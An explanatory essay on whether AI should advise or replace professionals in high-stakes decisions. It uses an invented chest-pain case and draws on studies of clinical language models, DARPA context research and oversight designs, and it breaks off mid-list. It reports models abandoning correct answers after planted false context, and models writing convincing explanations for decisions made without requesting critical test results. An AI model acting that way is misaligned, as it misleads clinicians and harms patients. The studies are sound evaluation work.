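# Should AI support or replace human judgement in high-stakes decisions?

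## Ways of sharing a decision between a person and an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions that trained professionals once made alone. Doctors use programs that list the diseases a patient might have, judges receive computed scores of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and military researchers have worked on software that chooses which casualty to treat first. How much the person still decides varies greatly between systems. *Support*, or augmentation, means the AI informs or advises and a person makes the decision. *Replacement*, or delegation, means the AI's choice takes effect without a person deciding the case.

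How a person and an AI system share a decision matters most when mistakes can do serious harm. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on how individuals face rare disasters, defines a high-stakes decision as one with a large possible loss, financial or emotional, and a high cost of reversing the choice. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), a paper on autonomous machines, lists severe consequences, high uncertainty or time pressure, and little chance of reversing an error. Reversibility matters especially when a machine is involved, because some ways of keeping a person in charge rely on that person undoing what the machine has done.

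High stakes don't make people reason well. Kunreuther and colleagues found that the threat of catastrophe does little to stop people from using rough rules of thumb, and that people get few chances to practise such decisions. In one experiment they describe, only 22% of participants asked for any information about probabilities before judging risky business decisions. Unaided human judgement is therefore a poor standard for judging the other options, and needs to be tested alongside them.

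### Two kinds of hard case

In an invented example, a man of 58 comes into an emergency room at night with chest pain. His heart tracing shows slight changes that would fit a heart attack, and early treatment for a heart attack usually includes a blood thinner. But chest pain can also come from a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, and a blood thinner can kill a patient who has one. A scan would tell the two apart in half an hour. The hospital has one scanner free, and a woman who may be having a stroke is waiting for it too.

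The scan will show whether the man has a torn aorta, and a researcher can then check who guessed correctly. But two experienced emergency doctors with the same facts could disagree about who should be scanned first, and later events might not show that either was wrong.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared the diagnoses of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, with those of two senior physicians, using the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. Other physicians scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. At triage, the first quick sorting of patients, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases. The medical reference service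 epocrates gives that version's triage figures as 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. Brodeur and colleagues caution that emergency decisions often centre on triage, on where to send the patient and on what to do immediately, and less on getting the diagnosis right.

Some of those decisions resemble choosing which of two patients gets the scanner first. DARPA, the US military research agency, calls them *difficult decisions*. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced a programme called In the Moment to match AI decision-makers to trusted people, defines them as decisions on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists, with uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values adding to the difficulty. By this definition, a diagnosis that many doctors get wrong is not a difficult decision, because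 it has a right answer. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, pointed out that the usual methods of testing an AI system don't work for difficult decisions, because they need people to agree on the right outcomes first. Engineers can test a self-driving car against traffic signs and the rules of the road, but they have no comparable standard for choosing between two patients who need the same scanner.

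*Accuracy*, the share of cases in which an output matches the truth, therefore applies to the torn aorta and not to the queue. Even for the aorta, it describes results across many past patients. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person making a decision does not yet know the truth, so she cannot tell from accuracy whether to rely on the machine or on herself this time. They also consider fairness, robustness, and the time and effort required to be important.

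A *recommendation* names an action, such as "scan first" or "give the blood thinner now", for a person to accept or reject. It goes further than a prediction because choosing an action also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Two people who agree that the chance of a tear is one in ten may still disagree about whether to delay treatment for half an hour.

### From a person alone to a system alone

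Suppose the hospital has an AI system that reads the man's whole record, including a four-year-old scan report that the doctor has had no time to open. The report mentions a slightly widened aorta. The doctor has heard that the pain began in the man's chest and then moved to his back, but nobody has typed this in. This is *private information*, which the human decision-maker has and the system lacks. Either fact is easy to discount alone, but together they make a tear a serious possibility. Without the information about the back pain, the system ranks a heart attack first at 80% and a tear second, and recommends the blood thinner.

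| Arrangement | What the doctor sees | Who acts | Who can reverse the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | The patient, and as much of the record as she opens | The doctor | The doctor or a colleague, if the treatment allows it |
| AI advises | The same, plus the AI's output | The doctor | The doctor or a colleague, if the treatment allows it |
| AI proposes, a person approves | A finished order, with or without reasons | The system, once the doctor approves | The doctor can refuse before anything happens |
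| AI acts, a person can stop it | A notice on a screen, if she is looking | The system | The doctor, until the action takes effect |
| A rule routes each case | The whole case, or nothing | The doctor or the system | The doctor in her own cases; in the others, at best a later reviewer |
| AI decides alone | Nothing beforehand | The system | Nobody in time; a later review can only help future patients |

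Working alone, the doctor knows about the back pain but not the old report. She may order the scan based on what the man told her, or she may not, because she is ten hours into a shift.

If the AI advises, she sees its list, with the old report cited beside the second item. She connects the report to the back pain and sends the man for a scan. Her choice is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The recommendation was wrong, but the advice still helped because it included a fact she didn't have.

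The timing of AI advice can affect a clinician's judgement. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, distinguish a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output, from a concurrent one, in which she sees the output from the start. They cite evidence that AI advice can anchor clinicians to a particular diagnosis. For example, a doctor who reads "heart attack, 80%" before seeing a patient may not ask where the pain has spread. AI systems also differ in how much advice they give. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts software that marks features on an X-ray one level below software that recommends a treatment plan, although the dentist decides in both cases.

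An AI that proposes an action does more of the work. The order for the blood thinner is already on the screen with the dose filled in, and the doctor releases it with one click. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) set out five levels of clinical autonomy and draw a boundary between advising and preparing such an order. Beyond that boundary, they want explicit, informed authorization for each case before the order goes out. A click alone doesn't guarantee that the authorization is informed. The doctor may read the reasons, think of the man's back and refuse, or she may approve the order in two seconds, as she did the thirty before it.

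Suppose the order instead goes to the nurse in five minutes unless the doctor cancels it. The screen might look almost the same, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the doctor's role is now different in kind. She was a "gate" when no order could go out without her approval, and she is now a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs without her. If another patient calls her away, the man gets the drug anyway, whereas under required approval he would have to wait until she returned. Liu and Liu place what they call the delegation boundary at the point where a system may act without someone authorizing that case at that time. By this test, a stop button counts as replacement, although hospitals may well present it as supervision.

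The value of a stop button depends on whether a person can use it before the action takes effect. If a system gives a patient a drug overnight and a doctor reads the log the next morning, the doctor can have the system changed for later patients, but it is too late to stop that dose. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which acts too fast for any driver to correct. A person can instead set the braking thresholds beforehand and revise them later.

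Routing moves the human judgement earlier still. A *deferral* rule sends some cases to a person and leaves the others to the AI. Jia and colleagues propose three routes: the AI alone, the clinician alone, or the clinician with access to the AI's prediction. They consider a rule based only on the AI's stated confidence insufficient, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and some outputs have far more serious consequences than others. They would also take into account the type of task, the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians. In the invented hospital, a rule that accepted the AI's decision above 75% confidence would leave the man's case to the AI, but adding a check for whether the treatment could kill him would send the case to the doctor. Jia and colleagues regard image reading in radiology and pathology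 as better suited to routing than intensive care, where patients vary more and change from hour to hour. An emergency room seems more like intensive care in these respects.

When the AI decides alone, the nurse gives the blood thinner on the system's order and no doctor considers the case. If the aorta is torn, this is a *contextual error*: the system lacked information about this man's situation, so it chose a treatment that is plausible for chest pain in general but wrong for him. The example understates what the system would presumably know, though, because a hospital that meant to let an AI decide alone would presumably have it question the patient first, and it might well ask whether the pain had moved. It would then have both facts, which is more than the doctor had when she worked alone.

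Many people would say that several of these arrangements keep "a human in the loop". The phrase fits the doctor who examined the man and weighed the AI's list against what he told her, the doctor who clicked through thirty-one orders and, used loosely, the doctor who could have cancelled the drug had she been looking at the screen. Baum and Laux would reserve it for people without whom the process cannot produce a decision, and they add that even such a person may approve decisions without properly checking them. In their view, a well-prepared supervisor with real power to intervene can protect patients better than someone who approves decisions that way.

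A person's role in the process also doesn't determine how independent her judgement is. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside separate legal reasoning, with a clinician who has supervised an intensive-care warning system for so long that she has absorbed its way of assessing risk. The clinician can still override the system, but it helped form the sense of danger she relies on when she does.

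### Three positions

Supporters of augmentation hold that AI should inform and advise while a person makes each decision. Supporters of replacement hold that the system should decide once it does better alone than professionals do, whether or not they use it. Others would divide decisions by type, giving some to the system, some to people and some to both.

In medicine, the first two positions clashed directly in August 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA* by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, argued that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI at cognitive medical tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment. The American Medical Association insists that physicians stay in the loop. Its chief executive,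 John Whyte, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

Part of the disagreement is over whether AI can gather the facts of a case. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) accepts that AI often outperforms doctors when given a curated set of facts, and expects it to learn to build an accurate picture from a messy real case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI already gathers information from patients better than physicians do. Wachter's remaining objection concerns what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and treatment, and how much patients will continue to value it.

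The positions also differ on whether human correction helps. Complementarity, the result that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, greatly strengthens the case for support. The *JAMA* paper, however, predicts that once the AI is consistently superior, people who step in to fix its errors will add more errors than they remove.

Accountability is a separate dispute that better accuracy would not end. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They hold that clinicians must still answer for treatment decisions, because an AI cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. Rodman is also a senior author of the Boston emergency-room study, so this view is unlikely to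 come from underrating AI.

Anyone who wants to divide decisions between a person and an AI system has to say which ones the system may make. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that handing over every decision is rational only if the system's values agree almost perfectly with one's own. But handing over a particular kind of decision can be rational despite real disagreement, if the system has a large enough advantage in knowledge or ability. For the torn aorta, superior knowledge could be reason enough. The order of the scanner queue depends on priorities, and the positions differ over whose priorities should count.

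## What it means for an AI system to interpret the context of a decision

An AI system could know more medicine than the doctor and still treat the man with chest pain incorrectly, because the right treatment also depends on details of his case that no textbook contains. These details make up the *decision context*, meaning the facts, norms, purposes and circumstances that change the right choice in a particular case. Interpreting this context takes several steps, and a system can fail at each of them.

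The system has to pick out the facts that matter. The man's record runs to hundreds of pages, and the slightly widened aorta appears in one line of a four-year-old scan report. If the doctor who ordered that scan was looking for kidney stones, a program that condenses the record to a page could easily drop the line.

It then has to work out what the facts mean for this man. A tear in the aorta can reach the arteries that feed the heart and produce the same changes on a heart tracing as a heart attack, so his tracing does little to rule out a tear. A system that gives each finding its usual meaning would miss this. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates a similar mistake with an example in which a patient known to have epilepsy collapses. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, which can cause a collapse, but the language model relies on the patient's history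 and answers "seizure".

Interpreting context also means understanding the purpose of a rule. Suppose the hospital sets a time limit for giving a blood thinner after a suspected heart attack. The limit exists to save heart muscle, and the people who wrote it were thinking of patients with no suspected tear. A system that treats meeting the limit as the goal will give the man the drug on schedule despite the suspected tear.

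The patient's record omits that his pain moved to his back. Nobody has measured his blood pressure in both arms, although a large difference between them would point to a tear in the aorta. If the system recommends a treatment without asking about the pain or the blood pressure, it has failed to interpret the context of the decision.

Finally, the system's choice has to change when the context calls for a different one. A system might list a torn aorta as a serious possibility, explain why a blood thinner would be dangerous, and then order the blood thinner anyway because it is the usual treatment for chest pain with an abnormal ECG.

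In practice these steps overlap. The doctor asks about the man's back because she has read the old report, and his answer may lead her to check the record again for something else.

### Is context a list of facts?

Computer scientists needed a definition of context once they began to build devices that respond to their surroundings. *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) proposed one that programmers could work with. Dourish quotes a version of it in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*: "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of entities". Typical examples are the location, identity and state of people and objects. The definition is so broad that it covers both a patient's home address and the colour of his shirt, and the programmer has to decide which information the task needs. That works for an electronic tourist guide, which needs little more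 than the visitor's location and interests, but in an emergency room this decision is most of the difficulty.

*Situation awareness*, a term from research on people who operate complex machinery, describes what a person does with such information. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley's three levels are perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A doctor with good situation awareness sees the old report, realizes that it could fit a tear, and foresees that a blood thinner would make the tear bleed. Projection is a useful addition to Dey's definition, which covers only the current situation. But Endsley's levels describe an accurate picture of whatever is relevant to the operator's goals,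 and they don't help with deciding whether to make an exception to the hospital's time limit.

Both accounts assume some way of telling which facts are relevant, and early AI researchers found this surprisingly hard to program. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*. A program that reasons in formal logic needs statements of both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Wheeling the man to the scanner changes his location but not his blood group, his allergies or the date of his last operation, and the program needed a separate statement that each of these stayed the same. Logicians later found compact ways to write this down. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett used the name for the broader puzzle of how anyone can keep to the relevant facts without first examining all the irrelevant ones. Language models ease this puzzle considerably, because they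 can read a long record in seconds and don't need a rule for every fact, but they may still give too little weight to the facts that matter.

Dourish has a more basic objection. He argues that engineers who follow definitions like Dey's wrongly assume that context is a kind of information, that they can say in advance what it includes, that what it includes stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that it is separate from the activity within it. In his view, people make things relevant by what they do. In his example of two people talking, where they are sitting is background until one of them says that the place is too public and they should move.

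Something similar could happen with the man in the emergency room. Cocaine can cause chest pain, so the doctor asks whether he has used any, and he says no while his wife is beside the bed. The doctor sends her to the front desk with a form and asks him again. The question made his wife's presence part of the context, and the doctor then changed that context by sending her away. A designer would be unlikely to include "wife in the room" in a list of inputs.

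Dourish's objection is strongest against systems with a fixed set of inputs, such as a risk score computed from ten boxes on a form. A language model that talks to a patient can follow up on whatever the patient mentions, and Dourish's argument does not show that only people can take part in such an exchange. The argument does give a reason to distrust tests in which a model receives a finished description of a case, because somebody has already decided what was relevant.

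### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose comparisons of statistical formulas with clinical experts mostly favoured the formulas, also gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a statistical table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg would put the chance near zero.

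Let *x* be the system's data, *y* the outcome, and S(*a*, *y*) a score for how well action *a* turns out when the outcome is *y*. The system cannot tell apart two people with the same *x*, so it has to treat them alike. The best it can do is choose best(*x*), the action with the highest expected score among everyone who shares that *x*. A human decision-maker who knows *x* and another fact *u* can choose best(*x*, *u*), the action with the highest expected score among people who share both. A broken-leg case is one in which best(*x*, *u*) differs from best(*x*).

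Suppose that, given *x*, the man with chest pain has an 80% chance of a heart attack and a 10% chance of a torn aorta. Suppose also that waiting for the scan does 20 units of harm if he is having a heart attack, and that the blood thinner does 100 units if his aorta is torn. The expected harm is then 16 units for waiting (0.8 × 20) and 10 for giving the drug at once (0.1 × 100), so best(*x*) is the drug. Now let *u* be the fact that the pain moved to his back, and suppose it changes the chances to 50% and 40%. The expected harm becomes 10 units for waiting and 40 for the drug, so he should have the scan first. A system that has only *x* would wrongly recommend the drug, even though its arithmetic is correct.

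People can make worse predictions when they know *u* than when they don't, although knowing it can't hurt someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in a hundred and never goes out when he does. The table's prediction that he will go out is right on 90 of the hundred Fridays, and a friend who corrects it only for the broken leg is right on 91. If she also overrules it on four other Fridays, for reasons unrelated to whether he goes out, she is right on only about 88. Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot unusual facts that a formula misses, but he insisted on counting how often their predictions came true.

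Once somebody writes *u* down and gives it to the system, it becomes part of *x*, and the person no longer has an advantage from knowing it. Meehl's comparisons assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same data, although he allowed that a clinician might be needed to observe a patient and record what she saw. Recht notes that as late as 1986 Meehl described computers as barely able to recognize printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed electronic health records. An automatic transcript of the consultation would include the man's remark about his back without anyone having to type it in.

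Private information therefore depends partly on how a hospital collects its data. If the only reason to leave a decision to the doctor is that she knows things the system doesn't, that reason gets weaker with every new source of data, though it probably won't disappear. Families tell doctors things they don't want in the record, and a doctor who types in only what seems important has already done part of the interpreting. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers. Recht reports that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

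### Calculating and judging

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that more facts would never be enough for a program to interpret context. He thought people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of shared practices, little of which anyone could write out as facts. A program that had only facts would need rules for deciding which of them apply, then rules for deciding when to use those rules, and so on without end. Dreyfus was mainly criticizing programs built from explicit rules, whereas modern neural networks learn from examples, so the endless chain of rules is not an obvious problem for them. His argument about bodies and needs still applies to them, for those who find it convincing.

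In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning*, the kind of calculation at which machines excel, from *judgement*, which he thinks requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone with judgement cares whether her picture of a situation is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. On this view, a system that processes the word "aorta" correctly has no stake in whether a patient's aorta is torn. A doctor's stake in the answer is part of why she would stop if something seemed wrong.

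One reply to Smith is that nobody can inspect a commitment, in a machine or in a doctor. Researchers can, however, observe how behaviour changes with context. They can add the back pain and see whether the recommendation changes, add the colour of the man's shirt and see whether it stays the same, or add a false statement and see whether the system rejects it. Smith's supporters might answer that a system could pass every such test and then fail on an unfamiliar case where a person who cared would have hesitated. They may be right, but this is a prediction about behaviour, and researchers can test it with stranger cases. Such tests cannot address Smith's point about responsibility, because a system could choose correctly every time and still be unable to take responsibility for its decisions.

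### Changing the case and watching the choice

Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, tested the last step, changing the choice. They took a disease and a drug that treats it, then added a complication that could make the drug a bad choice, such as an allergy, a second illness or an interacting medicine. The model had to pick a treatment from a list. The six large models tested were from 2024 to early 2026 and included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored 93% to 96% on MedQA, a standard set of exam-style medical questions, but only 62% to 69% on the 2,015 altered cases.

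That gap probably overstates the problem, because the two sets of questions differ in more than the added complication. The answer key also comes from a database of drug-disease links that doesn't account for dosage or severity, so some choices marked wrong may be defensible. On a narrower but more informative measure, a small open model, Qwen-3-8B, avoided the original drug only 41% of the time when the complication ruled it out. Training the model on the relevant medical facts in the form of treatment decisions raised this to 62%. Training it on the same facts as ordinary questions and answers left it at 40%, so the model seems to have needed practice in applying the facts to decisions more than it needed the facts themselves.

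In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the patient details in MedQA questions the same but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 questions. All six models, from early 2025 or before, did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely partly on familiar patterns of answers. However, they did not test a group of doctors on the altered questions, and people may also be reluctant to choose "None of the other answers".

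### Missing information

Both of those tests gave the model all the information it needed. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) required models to request it. They wrote up 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. In each round, a model read a short description, requested test results one at a time, and gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan when it was ready.

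Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had the highest overall score of the 32 models, at 68%. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). The average model obtained about 57% of this information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. In that round, models often stopped after one or two requests, and so did not obtain genetic results that were critical for choosing a treatment. Recommending a blood thinner without checking whether the pain has moved is the same failure to gather information before deciding.

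Braitsch and colleagues scored the models' written explanations, and 91% reached a threshold that earlier researchers had proposed for high-quality clinical reasoning. A doctor who read one might find nothing wrong with it, because the problem lay in the results the model had never requested. The models also fully corrected only about a third of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or partly right. The best models did much better, and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered in seven cases out of eight.

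*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a Stanford summary of research from 2025, describes the same pattern in earlier models, which performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. Many tests can't detect this weakness. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which introduces a set of 2,005 cancer-care decisions, criticizes earlier evaluations for rarely separating a failure to request missing information from other errors.

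### Misleading information

A system that responds to context also has to resist context that is false. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 10,932 medical questions and added to each a false but plausible sentence supporting a wrong answer. They tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all from early 2026. Average accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score on the original questions (84%), fell to 30%.

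Models gave up a correct answer 70% of the time when the false sentence looked like part of a guideline or a discharge note, compared with 19% when it was presented as the patient's own belief. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used most of the same questions to compare false evidence with a statement, given without any reason, that a particular wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the false evidence and 49% of the time after the unsupported statement.

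Distrusting patients' theories about their own illness is often sensible, but broken-leg facts frequently come from patients. A system that gave too little weight to the man's account of his pain would miss the most important information it could get. These experiments don't show whether models make this mistake, because the patients in them made false claims rather than describing symptoms. A system could also trust hospital records too much. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it reads as confirmed history.

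Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect reasonable changes of answer, because clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions were satisfied in only 84% of cases that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence. Accepting what appears to be a guideline is also more defensible when a model can't look anything up. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool on the hardest group of questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 82% to 16%. Warning models that the added text might be false helped much less, cutting the failure rate by 10 to 14 percentage points.

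### The newest models

All these medical tests used models that are at least a generation old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but on everyday puzzles and pictures instead of patients. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, which might rename the people involved or rearrange a picture. The relevant measure here is the share of groups in which a model answers every variant correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got all 16 answers right for 92% of the groups. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93% and 74% on the same measures.

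Most of the mistakes were in reading images. About 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle when a key detail had been changed, or from accepting a false premise. That is less than 1% of all the models' answers, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong. On this evidence, the newest models rarely miss a changed detail in a short question, but a patient's record contains far more information in which a changed detail could go unnoticed. People make these mistakes too. One question that Kelly and colleagues tried out on human volunteers asked about an event that had never happened, and three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

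## Research programmes that aim at contextual understanding

In the mid-2010s, DARPA saw the use of context as the next big step for AI. John Launchbury, who ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, divided AI technology into three "waves": hand-written rules, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. He explained them in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an essay published by Technica Curiosa.

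### Three waves

Launchbury gives TurboTax as an example of a system built on hand-written rules. Tax lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a taxpayer's figures. Programs like this reason well about a narrow subject, but they can't learn, and they perform badly in the natural world. When DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless cars in 2004, no car got further than eight miles. The cars' vision systems had trouble telling rocks from shadows.

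Five cars finished the course a year later, after their designers had turned to machine learning. Statistical learning also enabled computers to recognize faces and voices, but Launchbury called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one well-known case, an engineer altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a vision system classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Launchbury thought these systems had very little ability to reason and no real grasp of the context of their task.

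Launchbury used the term "contextual adaptation" for what should come next in AI. A system would build a model that explained what it perceived, and would use that model to reason and decide. A statistical system might need 50,000 or more examples to read handwritten digits well. Launchbury described an alternative that contains a model of how the hand moves to form each digit, so it can learn from one or two examples. A contextual system should also be able to give reasons for its conclusions, for instance that an animal is a cat because it has paws and fur. In the emergency room, such a system would have a model of how a torn aorta produces pain, and could use it to interpret an unusual symptom even if it had few examples of similar ones.

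### AI Next

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing programmes. DARPA's director, Steven Walker, said the aim was to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". He said machines lacked contextual reasoning, so their training had to cover every eventuality, which was impossible. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes future machines as more like colleagues than tools.

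Only part of the headline sum went to research on context. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative*, the plan covered all of the agency's AI investments, and its goals included faster security-clearance checks and lower power consumption. DARPA's later summary, *AI Next*, marks the campaign as complete and counts about 50 programmes. The two most closely related to context, both launched in 2019, were Machine Common Sense and SAIL-ON, which dealt with unexpected change.

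The Machine Common Sense programme tried to give computers the background knowledge that nearly all people share. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* describes two strategies. One was to build systems that learn about objects, places and the intentions of others from experience, as a child does. The other was to build systems that learn by reading the web and can then answer everyday questions.

For the child-like systems, Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) adapted experiments that psychologists use to find out what babies understand. The results were mixed. DARPA reported in June 2022 that robots trained only in simulation had improved. But when Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues compared neural networks with infants in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), the networks failed to capture what the infants understood about other people's actions.

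Learning by reading went better, though not quite as DARPA had planned. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) further trained T5, a general language model from Google, on six sets of common-sense questions. It set records on eight tests, scoring 90% on questions about everyday physics and 83% on questions about social situations. They also trained a smaller version on *knowledge graphs*, databases of common-sense facts, but this helped on only one test of six, and that test had been written using one of the databases. The format of the databases may partly explain this, but the model seems to have learned most of what it needed from ordinary text.

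SAIL-ON, which ran until 2023, tested whether a system could cope when its world changed without warning. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe the method. An agent (here, a program that acts towards a goal) learned an ordinary task, such as playing Monopoly, and at some point the evaluators secretly changed the rules. In chess, for example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. The teams that built the agents did not know what the changes would be. The main score was

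reaction performance = (adaptive agent's results after the change) ÷ (ordinary agent's results before it).

If the ordinary agent won 80% of its games before the change and the adaptive agent won 60% after it, the score was 0.75. A second score compared the two agents after the change, because the first could also be high if the change had made little difference.

Surprisingly, being able to describe what had changed did little to help an agent adapt. Some agents did well without adapting at all, because their way of playing didn't depend on the detail that had changed. Similarly, a doctor who always scans patients with severe chest pain would catch the torn aorta without knowing that the pain had moved, but would also order many unnecessary scans. Recognizing a change in context and acting well in the new context are therefore partly separate abilities, and a test of one poorly predicts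 the other.

### What language models changed

Large language models are statistical systems that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. In doing so, they acquired a great deal of background knowledge without anyone having to write the facts down or build a separate model of each subject. Launchbury had not foreseen this in the three-wave scheme, where he expected statistical learning to fall short on context. After ChatGPT appeared, he returned to the scheme in a talk called *The Trajectory of AI* to work out how to understand the new models.

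In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, by then deputy director of Launchbury's old office, said he had never been less certain about the right technical approach. He described the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that models will keep getting more intelligent as they grow and train on more data, because predicting text well requires an internal model of the world. Turek doubted that scaling alone would lead to human-level intelligence, and thought better algorithms would be critical.

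By late 2026, language models had met several of Launchbury's aims. They can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They also have plenty of common sense, at least in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra's near-perfect score on the short puzzles of *Humanity's First Exam* would have been hard to imagine in 2017. They reason well enough that o1, now two years old, beat two senior physicians at diagnosing emergency patients.

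Models only partly meet the aim of explaining their decisions. A model can easily say why it thinks a picture shows a cat, but in the blood-cancer cases that Braitsch and colleagues studied, models wrote good explanations for decisions they had made without critical test results. Individual reliability has improved a lot but is still uneven. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had lapses across repeated tries and close variants of the *First Exam* questions.

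AI is further from adapting to real novelty. Holder and colleagues still considered this one of AI's most significant challenges in 2025. They cite tests in which people beat AI agents at a version of the game Angry Birds with altered physics. Most of that research predates the current language models, which might well do better.

AI's common sense about physical objects also seems incomplete. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026), a set of tests for robots, includes one based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's work with infants. The robot briefly sees a ball under one of two raised mugs and has to remember where it is after the mugs drop and hide it. Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, a podcast with David Moore, one of the Machine Common Sense evaluators, describes the missing ability as generalizing to new situations without words or further training. This gap probably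 matters less for a system that reads records and talks to patients than for a robot.

### Context switching in medicine

DARPA wanted machines that could handle context in general. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) is about hospitals, where one model may have to serve many specialties, populations and kinds of user. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. Adam Rodman, a co-author, also worked on the Boston emergency-room study.

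Li and colleagues worry mainly about contextual error. In one of their examples, a patient comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious response is to remind the patient to make an appointment, which won't help if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no childcare or can't take time off work. Li and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors the patient's symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. This suggestion is less convincing than their account of the problem, since the patient would still need to see the specialist.

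Contextual errors can also come from the hospital's circumstances. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that reasonable-looking advice may conflict with local triage procedures or the hospital's list of approved drugs. Li and colleagues blame the way models are trained. Models are often trained on data from one hospital or region and then used in another, and many are trained on textbooks and exam questions that leave out the complications of real care.

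Developers have three usual ways to adapt a model, and Li and colleagues think all of them scale poorly:

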